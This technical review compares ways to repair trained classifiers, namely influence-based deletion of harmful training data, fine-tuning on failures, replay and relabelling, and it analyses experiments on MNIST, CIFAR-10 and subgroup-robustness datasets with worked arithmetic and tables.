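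They also argue that EWC captures less of this structure than it appears to, because it uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which misses interactions between weights. Suppose the curvature is 100 when the two weights move together and 1 when they move in opposite directions. Each weight alone has a curvature of 50.5, so the diagonal penalty can't distinguish the two directions. It predicts damage of 0.505 for both (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1), when the true figures are 1.0 and 0.01. Moser and colleagues show that in a whole layer, the largest curvature can exceed the average of the diagonal by a factor as large as the layer's width.

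Yin, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, treat EWC and related methods as quadratic approximations of the old loss. In their theory, too, the results depend on how accurate the curvature is. That may be why Zhu and colleagues gained nothing when they replaced their simple limit on weight changes with a rough estimate of the Fisher matrix.

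### Penalising changed outputs and replaying old data

Users care about a model's answers rather than its weights, so a penalty can apply directly to changes in the answers. *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors* (Khan and Swaroop, 2021) penalises differences between the new and old models' predictions on a set of old inputs, and also penalises changes to the weights.

For logistic regression and similar models, they prove that this can replace the old training data exactly. Let φᵢ be the features of training input i, yᵢ its label, and hᵢ(θ) the model's prediction. Leaving out the weight penalty for simplicity, the two gradients are

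training loss: Σ φᵢ·(hᵢ(θ) − yᵢ)

output penalty: Σ φᵢ·(hᵢ(θ) − hᵢ(θ̂))

Penalizing changes from the model's old predictions gives the same gradient as training on the old labels. The two gradients differ by Σ φᵢ·(hᵢ(θ̂) − yᵢ), the training gradient at the original weights, which is zero because training ended there. The penalty needs no labels, and a sample of inputs can be enough. In a test with neural networks on digits, applying it to 2% to 5% of the past data gave results close to full retraining and better than training again on the same examples with their labels.

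This equivalence is a drawback for repair if some of the old labels were wrong, because a penalty over all the old inputs also preserves the effect of those labels. For example, the original classifier gives a 7 mislabelled as a 1 a high probability of being a 1, and the penalty discourages any change to that prediction. Ordinary continual learning tries to preserve the old model, but in repair the old model contains the fault, so developers would have to find the suspect inputs and leave them out of the penalty.

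The most direct protection is replay, which mixes original training examples into the fine-tuning. *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* (2025) notes that weight penalties often do worse than replay, and that even the two together fall short of retraining on everything. How much replay helps depends on the proportions. Zhu and colleagues filled half of each batch with unchanged facts, but training passed over the changed facts ten times while using only about a tenth of the unchanged examples, and forgetting continued. Adding replay to the weight limit improved the best result only slightly, and in two of the three layers they tried, accuracy on the unchanged facts was lower than with the limit alone.

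### Deleting bad data compared with adding good data

Estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution is a simple enough problem that the two repairs can be compared exactly. Suppose the true mean is 0 and a developer has 100 measurements. Ninety are sound and average 0, and ten come from a faulty instrument and average 5. The model is the average of all 100 measurements, which is 0.5 instead of 0.

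| Change to the data | New average |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Delete the ten bad points | 0 |
| Delete five bad and five good points | 0.28 |
| Delete one bad and nine good points, as random removal would on average | 0.50 |
| Add ten correct points | 0.45 |
| Add 400 correct points | 0.10 |

Adding correct data only dilutes the error, while deleting bad points can eliminate it. Deletion improves the average even if it also removes many good points, as long as bad points are more common among the deleted points than the one in ten found in the data as a whole.

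Failure fine-tuning avoids dilution by giving the new points extra weight. Counting each of the ten correct points 40 times also brings the expected average to 0.1. But if each measurement varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the reweighted average has a standard deviation of 0.25. The figure is 0.04 with 400 separate points and 0.11 with the ninety that remain after deletion. The developer has overfitted by replacing a systematic error with dependence on ten particular measurements.

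The model's assumption that bad data caused the whole error favours deletion. If all 100 measurements were accurate but came from the wrong population, there would be no bad data to delete, and only new data could help.

Deletion also wastes whatever is correct in a bad example, such as the image in a picture of a 7 mislabeled as a 1. In *Retaining Beneficial Information from Detrimental Data for Neural Network Repair*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) therefore use clean examples to separate the useful information in suspected examples from the harmful, and train on the useful part. Their method improved models even when harmful examples were difficult to identify and many of the suspected examples were harmless, whereas methods that erased the suspected examples made the models worse.

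In the Gaussian example, the equivalent is to align the ten bad points with the rest. A developer who knows that the instrument reads 5 too high can subtract 5 and keep all 100 points, which reduces the standard deviation of the average to 0.100, from 0.105 with the ten deleted. If the developer has to estimate the offset by comparing the ten points with the other ninety, this gain disappears, because the correction shifts the ten so that their average matches that of the ninety. Alignment helps more when examples are wrong in one respect and informative in others, as mislabelled images are.

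### The combined objective

Combined repair aims for the posterior of a model that has learned the failures and never saw C, the harmful examples. Learning Q multiplies the old posterior by p(Q | θ), and deleting C divides it by p(C | θ). Up to a constant,

log p(θ | D without C, Q) = log p(θ | D) + log p(Q | θ) − log p(C | θ)

Tanno and colleagues derive the two changes separately, one for finding the harmful examples and the other for deleting them. Putting both into the EWC approximation gives an objective to maximise:

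log p(Q | θ) − log p(C | θ) − (N/2)·(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Φ (θ − θ̂) − (λ/2)·‖θ − θ̂‖²

Khan and Swaroop give an exact counterpart for logistic regression and similar models. When their penalty covers all the old inputs, adding the loss on a new example or subtracting the loss on an old one gives the same weights as retraining. The same argument applies to doing both at once. In practice, developers can also fine-tune on the query failures and the corrected training set together, which avoids subtracting any loss.

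The two new terms are far from independent. The developers chose C because it conflicts with Q. Starting from θ̂, learning Q moves the weights in the direction Φ⁻¹∇log p(Q | θ̂), and deleting C moves them in the direction −Φ⁻¹∇log p(C | θ̂). The overlap between the two directions, measured with the curvature Φ, is

−∇log p(Q | θ̂)ᵀ Φ⁻¹ ∇log p(C | θ̂)

This is the sum of the linear influence scores of the examples in C, up to a step-size factor. The developers picked examples with positive scores, so both steps must push the model in partly the same direction.

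For a given amount of damage ½dᵀΦd, the step d that raises log p(Q | θ) the most is along Φ⁻¹∇log p(Q | θ̂), the direction of the step from fine-tuning on the failures. So as long as the approximation holds, a long enough fine-tuning step can match any improvement that deletion makes on the query failures, with no more damage.

Using the same failures for both fine-tuning and deletion also compounds any labeling mistakes in them. If a query failure is labeled with the wrong answer, fine-tuning teaches the model that answer, and the influence scores mark correct training examples for deletion because they contradict it.

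### Where extra gains could come from

If combining the repairs does better than either alone, the reason must lie outside this first-order account of the query failures.

C may cover a wider range of inputs than the query failures do. In the digit experiment, the top 15% of the training set is 450 images, close to the roughly 400 query failures, so any gain there would have to come from variety rather than number. For the photographs, 15% is about 7,500 images, more than the query failures. But each example in C carries less information than a failure with its correct answer. Subtracting log p(C | θ) teaches the classifier that an image is not a 1, without indicating which of the other nine digits it is. The failures supply the right answer, and C could show the range of images for which the old answer was wrong. In the Gaussian example, the two repairs similarly help each other when identification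 is poor. Deleting five bad and five good points leaves an average of 0.28, and adding ten correct points that each count ten times lowers it to 0.13. After a perfect deletion, the added points have no systematic error left to correct.

Deletion also removes data that would pull the model back towards its old errors. When a classifier has memorised a bad label and gives it a probability of 0.99, the label's pull on the corresponding output is proportional to 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If fine-tuning on the failures lowers the probability to 0.5, the pull becomes fifty times stronger. Bad examples that had almost no effect at the original weights θ̂ therefore counteract the repair as soon as it starts to work, which a calculation at θ̂ does not capture. This matters only if the bad examples are still used in training, either through replay or in the next full retrain.

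The third candidate is protection from replaying clean data. Correctly labelled 4s stop the classifier from getting worse at 4s, and correctly labelled 1s and 7s rule out the swap, because it would now increase the loss on hundreds of examples. This benefit could be large, but hardly any of it depends on finding harmful examples, because the uncorrected training set contains the same 4s. To separate the explanations, one can fine-tune on the failures mixed with each of three versions of the training data: the corrected set, the full set, and a set with the same number of examples removed at random. If all three do equally well, replay accounts for the gain and the search for harmful examples was unnecessary. If the corrected set does better than both of the others, deleting harmful examples adds a benefit beyond replay.

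## The direct comparison on digit and photograph classifiers

In theory, failure fine-tuning should fix more errors than deletion and break more correct predictions, and combining the two may help. Tanno and colleagues measured the size of these effects on two standard image datasets in a NeurIPS 2022 paper. Most of their experiments are about deletion. They compare it with failure fine-tuning in one paragraph and one plot of an appendix, and they call those results preliminary.

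### Two classifiers with planted faults

The digits came from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels square. Neural networks learn MNIST easily, so Tanno and colleagues made the task harder by training on only 3,000 randomly chosen images, while keeping the whole test set. Their small network had four convolutional layers (layers that respond to local patterns in an image) and about 66,000 weights, going by the layer sizes they list. For the photographs, they trained a 50-layer ResNet with more than 20 million weights on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and tested it on another 10,000.

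The researchers set aside a tenth of the training set and trained for at most 100 passes through the data, stopping early if results on the set-aside tenth did not improve for five passes. They did not add shifted or mirrored copies of the training images, a common practice called data augmentation that usually raises accuracy.

The researchers flipped labels between similar classes, with a fixed probability for each pair. Because they had planted these errors, they knew which training images were mislabelled and could check whether an influence method found them. The design also favours deletion, because the planted errors cause many of the classifiers' failures. A developer whose model fails in a hospital could not assume that bad training examples are the cause.

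Tanno and colleagues don't state the original classifiers' accuracy, which matters for weighing the results, but one of their remarks allows an estimate for the digit classifier. They describe 5% of the original query set as about 20 images. The full query set would then have about 400 images and the whole failure set about 800 of the 10,000 test images, for an accuracy of about 92%. If they meant 5% of all the failures, the accuracy was about 96%.

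### Deleting the images with the highest scores

The researchers first tested how well influence scores find flipped labels. They sorted the training images from most to least harmful and counted the flipped labels as they went down the list. EWC-influence found them sooner than linear influence or SGD-influence. The 16 digits it ranked as most harmful were all labeled 1 or 6, and the 16 photographs were all labeled "bird" or "cat". The images it ranked as least harmful came from the same classes but had correct labels.

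Finding wrong labels is only useful if deleting them repairs the model, so Tanno and colleagues deleted more and more of the highest-ranked images, fine-tuned the original classifier on the rest each time, and measured failure accuracy and maintenance accuracy over five runs. EWC-influence raised failure accuracy the most, and maintenance accuracy fell little, if at all. Every influence method fixed more failures than deleting images at random did.

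The maintenance accuracy curves start at 100% with nothing deleted, so the first point is the original model. The comparison therefore lacks a control model fine-tuned again on the full data. Random removal is a fair substitute here, because fine-tuning after deleting a few random images is almost the same as fine-tuning on everything.

They also compared the influence methods with a "semi-oracle", the original classifier fine-tuned on the training data without the flipped labels. This is roughly what a developer would get from a perfect audit of the labels. On MNIST, all the influence methods reached higher failure accuracy than the semi-oracle after deleting about 1,000 images. Tanno and colleagues conclude that the flipped labels were a major cause of the failures but that other training images were harmful too.

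A thousand images is a third of the training set, though, and deleting that many could raise failure accuracy while lowering accuracy on other images. Influence methods pick images that conflict with the failures, and a badly written 1 with a correct label conflicts with a failed 7 that looks like it. Deleting many such 1s makes the classifier more likely to answer 7. It then gets some of the failed 7s right but some 1s wrong, and failure accuracy counts only the 7s. If the original classifier was 92% accurate, losing one point of maintenance accuracy cancels a gain of 11.5 points in failure accuracy. So beating the semi-oracle on failures doesn't by itself mean that the classifier became better overall.

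With about 20 query failures instead of 400, every method still beat the semi-oracle on held-out MNIST failures. The smaller query set hurt maintenance accuracy most. That accuracy fell more steeply for EWC-influence than for the other methods but stayed at least as high as theirs. In this test the researchers deleted every image with a harmful score, however small, and a network overfitted to 20 failures probably gives such scores to many good images. A developer with few failures may do better to delete a small, fixed number of the highest-ranked examples.

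### Corrupted images that did little harm

In another set of experiments, Tanno and colleagues corrupted training images but kept their labels correct. They chose four classes of digits (1, 6, 7 and 9) and four classes of photographs (plane, bird, cat and dog), and added random noise to 30% of the training images in each of these classes. For digits, they used salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. The corrupted images made up about 12% of each training set, or about 360 digits and 6,000 photographs. They then computed influence scores using half of the test failures in the corrupted classes.

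Very few of the 1,000 digits and 20,000 photographs that EWC-influence ranked highest were corrupted. Yet deleting the images it selected fixed more failures than deleting those chosen by any other method. Removing all the corrupted images and retraining fixed few failures, although an engineer looking through the training set would probably have blamed these noisy images first.

The highest-ranked images came from the classes without noise. Many were ambiguous, such as misshapen digits and close-ups of vehicles, and one was a 3 mislabeled as a 5 in the original MNIST data. Tanno and colleagues suggest that the noise harmed the model by reducing the number of clean images in the corrupted classes. Each digit class had about 300 training images, so a corrupted class kept about 210 clean ones. Deleting images from the other classes restores the balance.

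If that is the explanation, the method may have worked by changing how often the classifier gives each answer, more than by finding individually harmful images. The six clean digit classes had only about 1,800 images between them. If most of the 1,000 deletions came from those classes, the classifier would lean towards 1, 6, 7 and 9, the only digits among the query failures. Maintenance accuracy stayed close to that of the other methods, but they had deleted just as many images. Comparing the method with ordinary random removal can't rule this out, because random removal leaves the class proportions about the same. A better control would randomly delete as many images from each class as the method did.

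The third kind of fault was adversarial poisoning. The researchers took classifiers trained on clean data and used the fast gradient sign method to alter images slightly in the direction that raised those classifiers' loss. They gave each altered image the label that the fooled classifier had predicted, so a photograph of a cat might enter the training set labelled as a deer. These images were harmful, and removing all of them raised failure accuracy significantly. Most influence methods detected them better than chance, but deleting the highest-ranked images fixed many more failures than removing all the poisoned ones did. The flipped digits showed the same pattern, and the same two explanations are possible here.

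### EWC-deletion and Newton removal

In all these tests, the researchers removed the effect of the harmful images by fine-tuning on the corrected training set. For the classifiers with flipped labels, they also chose the top 15% of images by EWC-influence and tried the two methods that change the weights directly, EWC-deletion and Newton-update removal. They varied the step size of the Newton update and the strength of the EWC penalty to get a range of tradeoffs between failure accuracy and maintenance accuracy for each method.

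On MNIST, EWC-deletion had a considerably better tradeoff than Newton removal and came much closer to fine-tuning on the corrected set. On CIFAR-10, the two methods were close to tied. EWC-deletion's best failure accuracy was 5 points higher, and its best maintenance accuracy was lower by less than a point. These differences can't be added to tell which method got more photographs right, because a method's best failure accuracy and best maintenance accuracy usually come from different settings. Even if they could be, a gain of five points in failure accuracy would outweigh a loss of one point in maintenance accuracy only if the original classifier was right less than 83% of the time.

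Neither method clearly improved on the simpler method of fine-tuning on the corrected set, which Tanno and colleagues call the "best deletion-based approach" when they discuss failure fine-tuning. On this evidence, a developer who still has the training data has little reason to subtract the harmful examples' influence from the weights.

### Training on the failures instead

The direct comparison uses the same two classifiers, trained on data with flipped labels. Tanno and colleagues fine-tuned each classifier on its query failures with an L2 penalty, using the loss on a held-out portion of those failures to decide when to stop. They compared the result with fine-tuning on the corrected training set.

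Failure fine-tuning fixed more of the held-out failures than deletion repair did on both datasets, so the classifiers had not merely memorised the query failures. But its maintenance accuracy was lower, by 6 points on MNIST and 21 points on CIFAR-10. The researchers say that combining the query failures with the corrected training set gave the best tradeoff between the two scores, and they take this as a sign that the repairs complement each other.

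The researchers took two standard precautions when fine-tuning, stopping early and penalising weight changes, but the fine-tuned model still misclassified a fifth of the photographs that the model repaired by deletion classified correctly. The L2 penalty may have restrained harmless weight changes while allowing damaging changes to sensitive weights. Another possible cause is that ResNets normalise their internal signals using running averages over the training images. Training only on failures, many of them cats and dogs, would shift those averages, and a penalty on the weights does not restrain them. The small digit network, as the researchers describe it, has no normalisation layers. They did not test either explanation.

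They also don't say how strong the penalty was, so the losses of 6 and 21 points are results at particular settings, not fixed properties of failure fine-tuning. A fair comparison would cover the whole range of tradeoffs each method can reach.

### What the lost predictions cost

The appendix plots the failure accuracies but does not give the numbers. Since a point of maintenance accuracy is worth a/(1 − a) points of failure accuracy, we can still calculate how many more failures fine-tuning would have to fix than deletion to make up for its losses in total accuracy.

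| Assumed original accuracy | Extra failure accuracy needed to repay 6 points (digits) | Extra failure accuracy needed to repay 21 points (photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 points | 49 points |
| 80% | 24 points | 84 points |
| 90% | 54 points | impossible |
| 92% | 69 points | impossible |
| 96% | impossible | impossible |

A figure is "impossible" if it is above 100. This happens when the original accuracy is above about 83% for the photographs and about 94% for the digits.

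At the estimated 92% accuracy, the digit classifier got about 9,200 test images right and 800 wrong. A loss of 6 points means that fine-tuning on failures breaks about 550 correct predictions that deletion would have kept. To make up for this, fine-tuning would have to fix about 550 more of the 800 failures than deletion did, which is possible only if deletion fixed fewer than a third of them. For the photograph classifier, the flipped labels and lack of data augmentation make a low original accuracy plausible. But even at 80%, the percentage of failures fixed would have to be 84 points higher for fine-tuning than for deletion, which is possible only if deletion fixed at most 16% of them.

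Fine-tuning on failures alone was very probably the worse repair for the photographs by total accuracy, and probably for the digits too. The ranking would change only if old errors were much worse than new ones. If the photograph classifier was 80% accurate and fine-tuning led deletion by 40 points on the failures, fine-tuning would fix 800 more old errors but make 1,680 more new ones. It would then be the better repair only if an old error were more than twice as bad as a new one.

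By the same arithmetic, the combined repair beats both of the others on total accuracy if it keeps most of the maintenance accuracy of deletion repair and gains even a few points on the failures. It also comes out ahead in the researchers' plot for both datasets. It is still uncertain why it works.

### How much of the combined gain comes from deletion

Tanno and colleagues don't report a run that trains on the query failures together with the original, uncorrected training set. The combined repair differs from failure fine-tuning in two ways, adding thousands of old examples and leaving out the harmful ones, and any improvement could come from either. They also don't report a combined run that removes the same number of training images at random.

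They also don't explain how they combined the two sets, and different methods would give quite different results. Pooling about 400 failed digits with the 2,550 images left after a 15% deletion would make about one training image in seven a failure. For the photographs, with an original accuracy of 80%, the proportion would be about one in 40, and the failures might have little effect unless they were given extra weight. A developer could instead train on the corrected set first and the failures afterwards, but nothing would preserve the old predictions during the second stage. It's also unclear whether the combined runs kept the L2 penalty.

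An earlier paper with two of the same authors, *A Principled Approach to Failure Analysis and Model Repairment* (2021), comes close to providing the missing control. Henn, Sakamoto and colleagues repaired two medical models without deleting any training examples. One model sorted small images of bowel tissue into benign and malignant, and the other located catheters in ultrasound images from inside pigs' hearts. In the runs that used all the training failures, they fine-tuned on the failures alone, on the failures alone with EWC, or on a set in which half the examples were cases the model had previously got right.

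| Model and repair | Maintenance accuracy | Failure accuracy, averaged over failure types | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, original | 100% | 0% | 91% |
| Tissue, failures only | 19% | 74% | 24% |
| Tissue, failures only, with EWC | 27% | 70% | 30% |
| Tissue, failures and correct cases | 90% | 62% | 88% |
| Catheters, original | 100% | 0% | 59% |
| Catheters, failures only | 64% | 63% | 66% |
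| Catheters, failures only, with EWC | 51% | 59% | 56% |
| Catheters, failures and correct cases | 86% | 61% | 78% |

Training on failures alone almost reversed the tissue classifier's answers. Because there are only two possible answers, changing a wrong answer always corrects it. The classifier changed its answer on 81% of the cases it used to get right and about 74% of those it used to get wrong, so its high accuracy on the failures reflects hardly any ability to tell the two apart. This is close to the swap of 1s and 7s that is possible when the objective covers only the failures. After training on a mixture, the classifier changed 10% of the right answers and about 62% of the wrong ones, which is a real repair.

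Adding correct cases raised maintenance accuracy by 71 points for tissue and 22 points for catheters, with no search for harmful data. The catheter gain roughly equals the gap between failure fine-tuning and deletion on CIFAR-10. When Henn and colleagues repaired one type of failure at a time, mixing in correct cases also raised maintenance accuracy, from 81% to 91% for tissue and from 32% to 73% for catheters. Old examples probably account for much of what the combined repair preserved in the experiments with flipped labels.

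Even with mixing, the tissue repair lowered total accuracy from 91% to 88%. Because the model was already 91% accurate, a loss of 10 points would cancel the gain from fixing every failure. The catheter model had far more errors to fix and gained 19 points.

The analogy with the missing control is imperfect because Henn and colleagues took their correct cases from data collected after deployment, not from the original training set. They also chose cases that the model already answered correctly, which would exclude most planted errors. In the flipped-label experiments, replaying the uncorrected training set would bring back the wrong labels, which work against the repair. Deletion could therefore have a benefit that could not be measured in these medical experiments, most plausibly in failure accuracy.

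However, replay may also affect failure accuracy, and the evidence is mixed on whether it raises or lowers it. For tissue, mixing lowered it by about 12 points. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found a benefit for language models. They trained 150-million-parameter models on general web text, then fine-tuned them on a small amount of text about mathematics, code or following instructions. Replaying web text during fine-tuning reduced the loss on new text of the target kind as much as using up to 1.87 times the target data would. In a larger model, replay raised accuracy on web-navigation tasks by up to 4.5%.

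The gain was largest when the earlier training had included little of the target material, and it disappeared for code when most of the target text was already in that training data. The digit classifier had been trained on hundreds of 1s and 7s, so it might gain little. But probably few of them were as badly written as the ones it failed on, so the gain could be larger. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) gives a reason to expect some benefit. It treats the old data as an extra term in the loss, which limits both forgetting and overfitting to a small fine-tuning set.

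Replaying old data during fine-tuning may also let developers train harder on the failures. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned small English models on Spanish text and found that replay allowed larger training steps without the forgetting they otherwise cause. If the same holds for image classifiers, a combined run can continue past the point where fine-tuning on the failures alone would have ruined the remaining predictions, and its better tradeoff would not come from deletion. However, in stress tests of a reasoning model, *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) found that replay reduced the loss of earlier ability but did not prevent it.

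How much deletion helps probably also depends on the fault. Tanno and colleagues tried the combination only on classifiers with flipped labels, whose training data directly contradict the corrections. Removing every randomly corrupted image fixed few failures, and the deletions that did help may have worked by rebalancing the classes. A developer could get that effect without deleting anything by showing the classifier more images from the neglected classes during replay.

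## Experiments on deletion: what happens when the wrong examples are removed

Tanno and colleagues found that deletion repair fixed many failures and broke few correct predictions. But they had planted the faults themselves, and they usually deleted only the images with the highest influence scores. A developer with an ordinary dataset will delete some good examples and miss some bad ones. Other experiments measure how much these mistakes harm the model, and some try correcting the suspect examples instead of deleting them.

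### Clean examples on the deletion list

An influence method can easily flag good examples, because it can give a correctly labelled image that is hard to label much the same score as a mislabelled one. Human annotators make mistakes mostly on these hard images, whereas planted errors follow a simple rule.

In the Gaussian example, deletion would still remove about 70% of the error if a quarter of the ten deleted points were good. Deleting good examples by mistake can do more harm in neural networks. Huang and colleagues found that deleting suspected examples made models worse when many of those examples were harmless.

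The damage probably also depends on the removal method. Newton-update removal and EWC-deletion lower the probability of every label on the list, so each clean image on it pushes the network away from a right answer. Fine-tuning on the remaining data only stops reinforcing that answer.

### Bad examples that stay in the training set

A list of bad examples can also be incomplete. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) considers developers who audit a random sample of their training data and so know only some of the bad examples. The researchers varied the known share of bad examples from 10% to 100% and ran every test with three seeds.

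The experiments tested two kinds of fault. One was swapped labels for half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10, or 10% of the training set. The other was a backdoor, planted by adding a small white patch to some images and labelling them all as the same class. A model trained on these images learns to predict that class whenever the patch appears.

Retraining from scratch without the known bad images did not remove the backdoor, even when the developers had identified 80% of them and the bad images made up only 1% of the training data. In CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images, so removing 80% of them leaves 100. Goel and colleagues found similar trends when they poisoned only 0.2% of the data, which is also 100 images. The images the developers missed were probably enough to teach the retrained model the backdoor.

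Privacy researchers treat retraining without the deleted data as the gold standard, because people who request deletion specify exactly which data to remove. That standard fails when unidentified bad data remain in the training set, as *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) points out.

One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed the backdoor when the developers knew only 10% of the poisoned images. It shrinks the weights that matter much more to the known bad examples than to the rest of the data. All the poisoned images share the same patch, so a few of them may be enough to locate the weights that respond to it. But the method considerably lowered overall accuracy, and it failed completely on the swapped cat and dog labels. A network probably has no separate weights for confusing cats with dogs, so shrinking the weights involved would also damage its ability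 to recognise them.

Goel and colleagues do not use information from the model's wrong predictions in their study. A developer who knows which queries the model got wrong can use them to search the whole training set for bad examples that the audit missed. Fine-tuning on these failures can also counteract bad examples that nobody has found, at least until the next full retrain.

### Reusing part of a suspect example

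Huang and colleagues keep the useful information in suspected examples instead of deleting them entirely. They use a set of clean examples to find the harmful data and to separate its useful part from the rest. Their method outperformed the methods they compared it with at both finding harmful data and repairing the model.

This should make a wrongly flagged example do less harm. If the method flags a correctly labelled 7, nearly everything in the example is useful, so the model may lose little, whereas deletion would discard the whole image.

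The method combines the two repairs. Developers search the training data for harmful examples and try to remove their bad effects, as in deletion repair, but they also use a clean set of trusted examples to show what the model should have learned, as in failure fine-tuning. The clean set can also include cases that the model already gets right.

Some of the gain may come from the clean set itself, because even a modest number of reliable labels helps when many of the others are wrong. The right baseline is therefore a model fine-tuned on the clean set alone. Only the gain beyond that baseline comes from finding and reusing the flagged examples.

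### Relabelling harmful examples

A simpler way to reuse a harmful example is to change its label. RDIA, the method in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling* (Kong, Shen and Huang, 2022), computes linear influence scores using a clean validation set, relabels the training examples whose scores exceed a threshold, and retrains the model. With only two classes, relabelling means switching to the other class.

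Relabelling acts in the same direction as deletion but more strongly. In logistic regression, an image whose current label has probability p pulls the model's output towards that label in proportion to 1 − p. Deletion removes this pull. Relabelling also adds a pull of p the other way, so the total change is 1, and

effect of relabelling = effect of deletion ÷ (1 − p)

If the model has memorised a wrong label and gives it a probability of 0.99, relabelling has 100 times the effect of deletion. Relabelling therefore works in the very case where deleting the image and fine-tuning on the rest may barely change the weights. Kong and colleagues use this relation between the two effects to prove that relabelling harmful examples reduces test loss more than deleting them does. The proof relies on the first-order influence estimate and assumes that each example affects the test loss independently.

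The multiplier also applies when the method flags a correctly labelled image by mistake. At a probability of 0.95, the same estimate implies that changing the label does about 20 times as much damage as deleting the image.

With more than two classes, RDIA gives the image a soft label instead of trying to find the true one. The soft label spreads weight over several classes, with somewhat more on those to which the model already assigns higher probability. This changes the image's loss from −log p to −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the original label. Training on a 7 mislabelled as a 1 then mainly teaches the model that the image is not a 1.

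In Kong and colleagues' own tests with logistic regression, RDIA matched or beat deletion on all ten datasets, with no wrong labels added. They measured test loss, so the results do not separate failure accuracy from maintenance accuracy. Some of the image results were as follows (LeNet is a small convolutional network):

| Task and model | Loss with no repair | Loss after deletion | Loss after RDIA |
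|---|---|---|---|
| 1s and 7s, logistic regression | 0.0245 | 0.0221 | 0.0207 |
| Cats and dogs, logistic regression | 0.5952 | 0.5946 | 0.5806 |
| All ten digits, LeNet | 0.0283 | 0.0256 | 0.0251 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 1.1641 | 1.1721 | 1.2631 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 0.7744 | 0.7859 | 0.6052 |

On CIFAR-10, however, LeNet performed worse with RDIA than with either deletion or no repair. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of the original classifier, which made the harmful examples hard to identify. With the larger network, RDIA cut the loss by 22%.

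The threshold also matters. For the 1s and 7s, relabelling 71 of the 11,684 training images lowered the loss to 0.0207. A looser threshold relabelled 530 images and raised the loss to 0.0903, nearly four times what it was without any repair. But when Kong and colleagues flipped 80% of the labels beforehand, the same looser threshold gave the best result. They chose the threshold using the clean validation set, so a developer without reliable labels would not know which threshold to use.

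Much of RDIA's success may come from the validation set. With 40% of the labels flipped, RDIA's loss fell from 0.343 to 0.085 as the validation set grew from 100 to 1,000 images. With 50% flipped at random, the labels contain no information about which images are 1s and which are 7s. The unrepaired model had a loss of 0.694, about the same as guessing, but RDIA reduced the loss to 0.041, so it must have learned the difference from the validation images. None of the methods Kong and colleagues compare it with trains on those images directly.

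Their evidence is stronger for a variant that flags examples with high loss during training instead of computing influence. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels randomly wrong, it reached 77.3% accuracy, compared with 70.9% for a method that used only the low-loss examples and 55.6% for ordinary training, so reusing the suspect images worked better than ignoring them. Flagging examples took 0.6 seconds for the larger CIFAR-10 network, while computing influence took seven to nine hours. But the variant can find only errors that produce a high loss, not correctly labelled examples that harm the model in other ways.

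### Deleting examples that hurt a minority group

Correctly labelled examples can harm a model by teaching it a shortcut. *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) studied a classifier that judges whether people in photographs are young or old. Its training set had 40,000 photographs from the majority groups, young women and old men, but only 10,000 of old women and young men. A model can do well on such data by guessing age from gender, and this one classified only 56.7% of its worst group correctly.

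Developers often deal with this by balancing the data, which here means deleting 30,000 photographs at random from the majority groups. But not every majority photograph encourages the shortcut. Balancing also requires a group label for every training image, while Jain and colleagues' method, D3M, requires them only for a small validation set.

D3M uses an attribution method called TRAK to estimate how much each training example z helps the model on each validation example. Because these estimates vary from one training run to another, the researchers average them over 100 runs. They then average the estimates within each group g to get τ(z, g), and combine the groups into one score:

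A(z) = Σ exp(loss on g)·τ(z, g) ÷ Σ exp(loss on g)

A negative score means the example is harmful, which is the opposite of the sign convention for the influence scores above. The researchers delete every example with a negative score and retrain from scratch.

Suppose there are only two groups, with losses of 1.5 and 0.2, which give them weights of 0.79 and 0.21 in the score. A photograph that harms the failing group by 0.3 and helps the other by 0.5 scores −0.13, so D3M deletes it. If it helped the other group by 1.5 instead, it would score +0.09 and stay. D3M therefore gives some weight to the effect on the group the model already handles well, whereas the influence scores in Tanno and colleagues' framework count only the effect on the failures.

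D3M removed about 10,000 photographs (or 12,500, by a ratio in the paper's introduction) and did better than balancing the groups. Jain and colleagues also tried deleting photographs at random, either from the whole dataset or only from the majority groups, and D3M improved worst-group accuracy more efficiently than both. Rebalancing the groups therefore can't explain the whole gain. Tanno and colleagues had no comparable control, so they could not rule out rebalancing as the explanation for some of their results.

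The researchers repeated the test on three other datasets, where the shortcuts were using gender to predict hair colour, the background to predict the type of bird, and negation words to predict the relation between two sentences. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy in the worst group, then the average of the groups' accuracies.

| Dataset | No repair | Balancing by deletion | D3M | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
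| Age (CelebA-Age) | 56.7% / 78.0% | 68.5% / 77.6% | 75.6% / 81.1% | 70.4% / 80.7% |
| Hair colour (CelebA-Blond) | 45.9% / 82.6% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 90.0% / 91.1% | 88.4% / 91.9% |
| Birds (Waterbirds) | 57.9% / 83.4% | 85.5% / 87.0% | 87.2% / 91.5% | 89.0% / 90.9% |
| Sentences (MultiNLI) | 67.2% / 80.9% | 67.8% / 73.6% | 75.5% / 81.5% | 74.7% / 82.1% |

Balancing the dataset by deleting examples lowered the sentence classifier's average accuracy by 7 points and barely improved its accuracy on the worst group. D3M improved both on all four datasets.

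DFR, a form of repair by further training, keeps the features the original model learned and fits a new final layer on a validation set with equal numbers of examples from each group. D3M did better than DFR on the worst group in three datasets, but DFR did better on the birds dataset, where the validation set had 133 examples from the worst group and the training set had only 56. Fine-tuning is the natural choice when the trusted data, such as this validation set, contain more relevant examples than the training data.

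The average accuracies of D3M and DFR differed by less than a point on every dataset, so further training does not always cause losses as large as the 21 points that Tanno and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. DFR trains on examples from every group and leaves the earlier layers unchanged.

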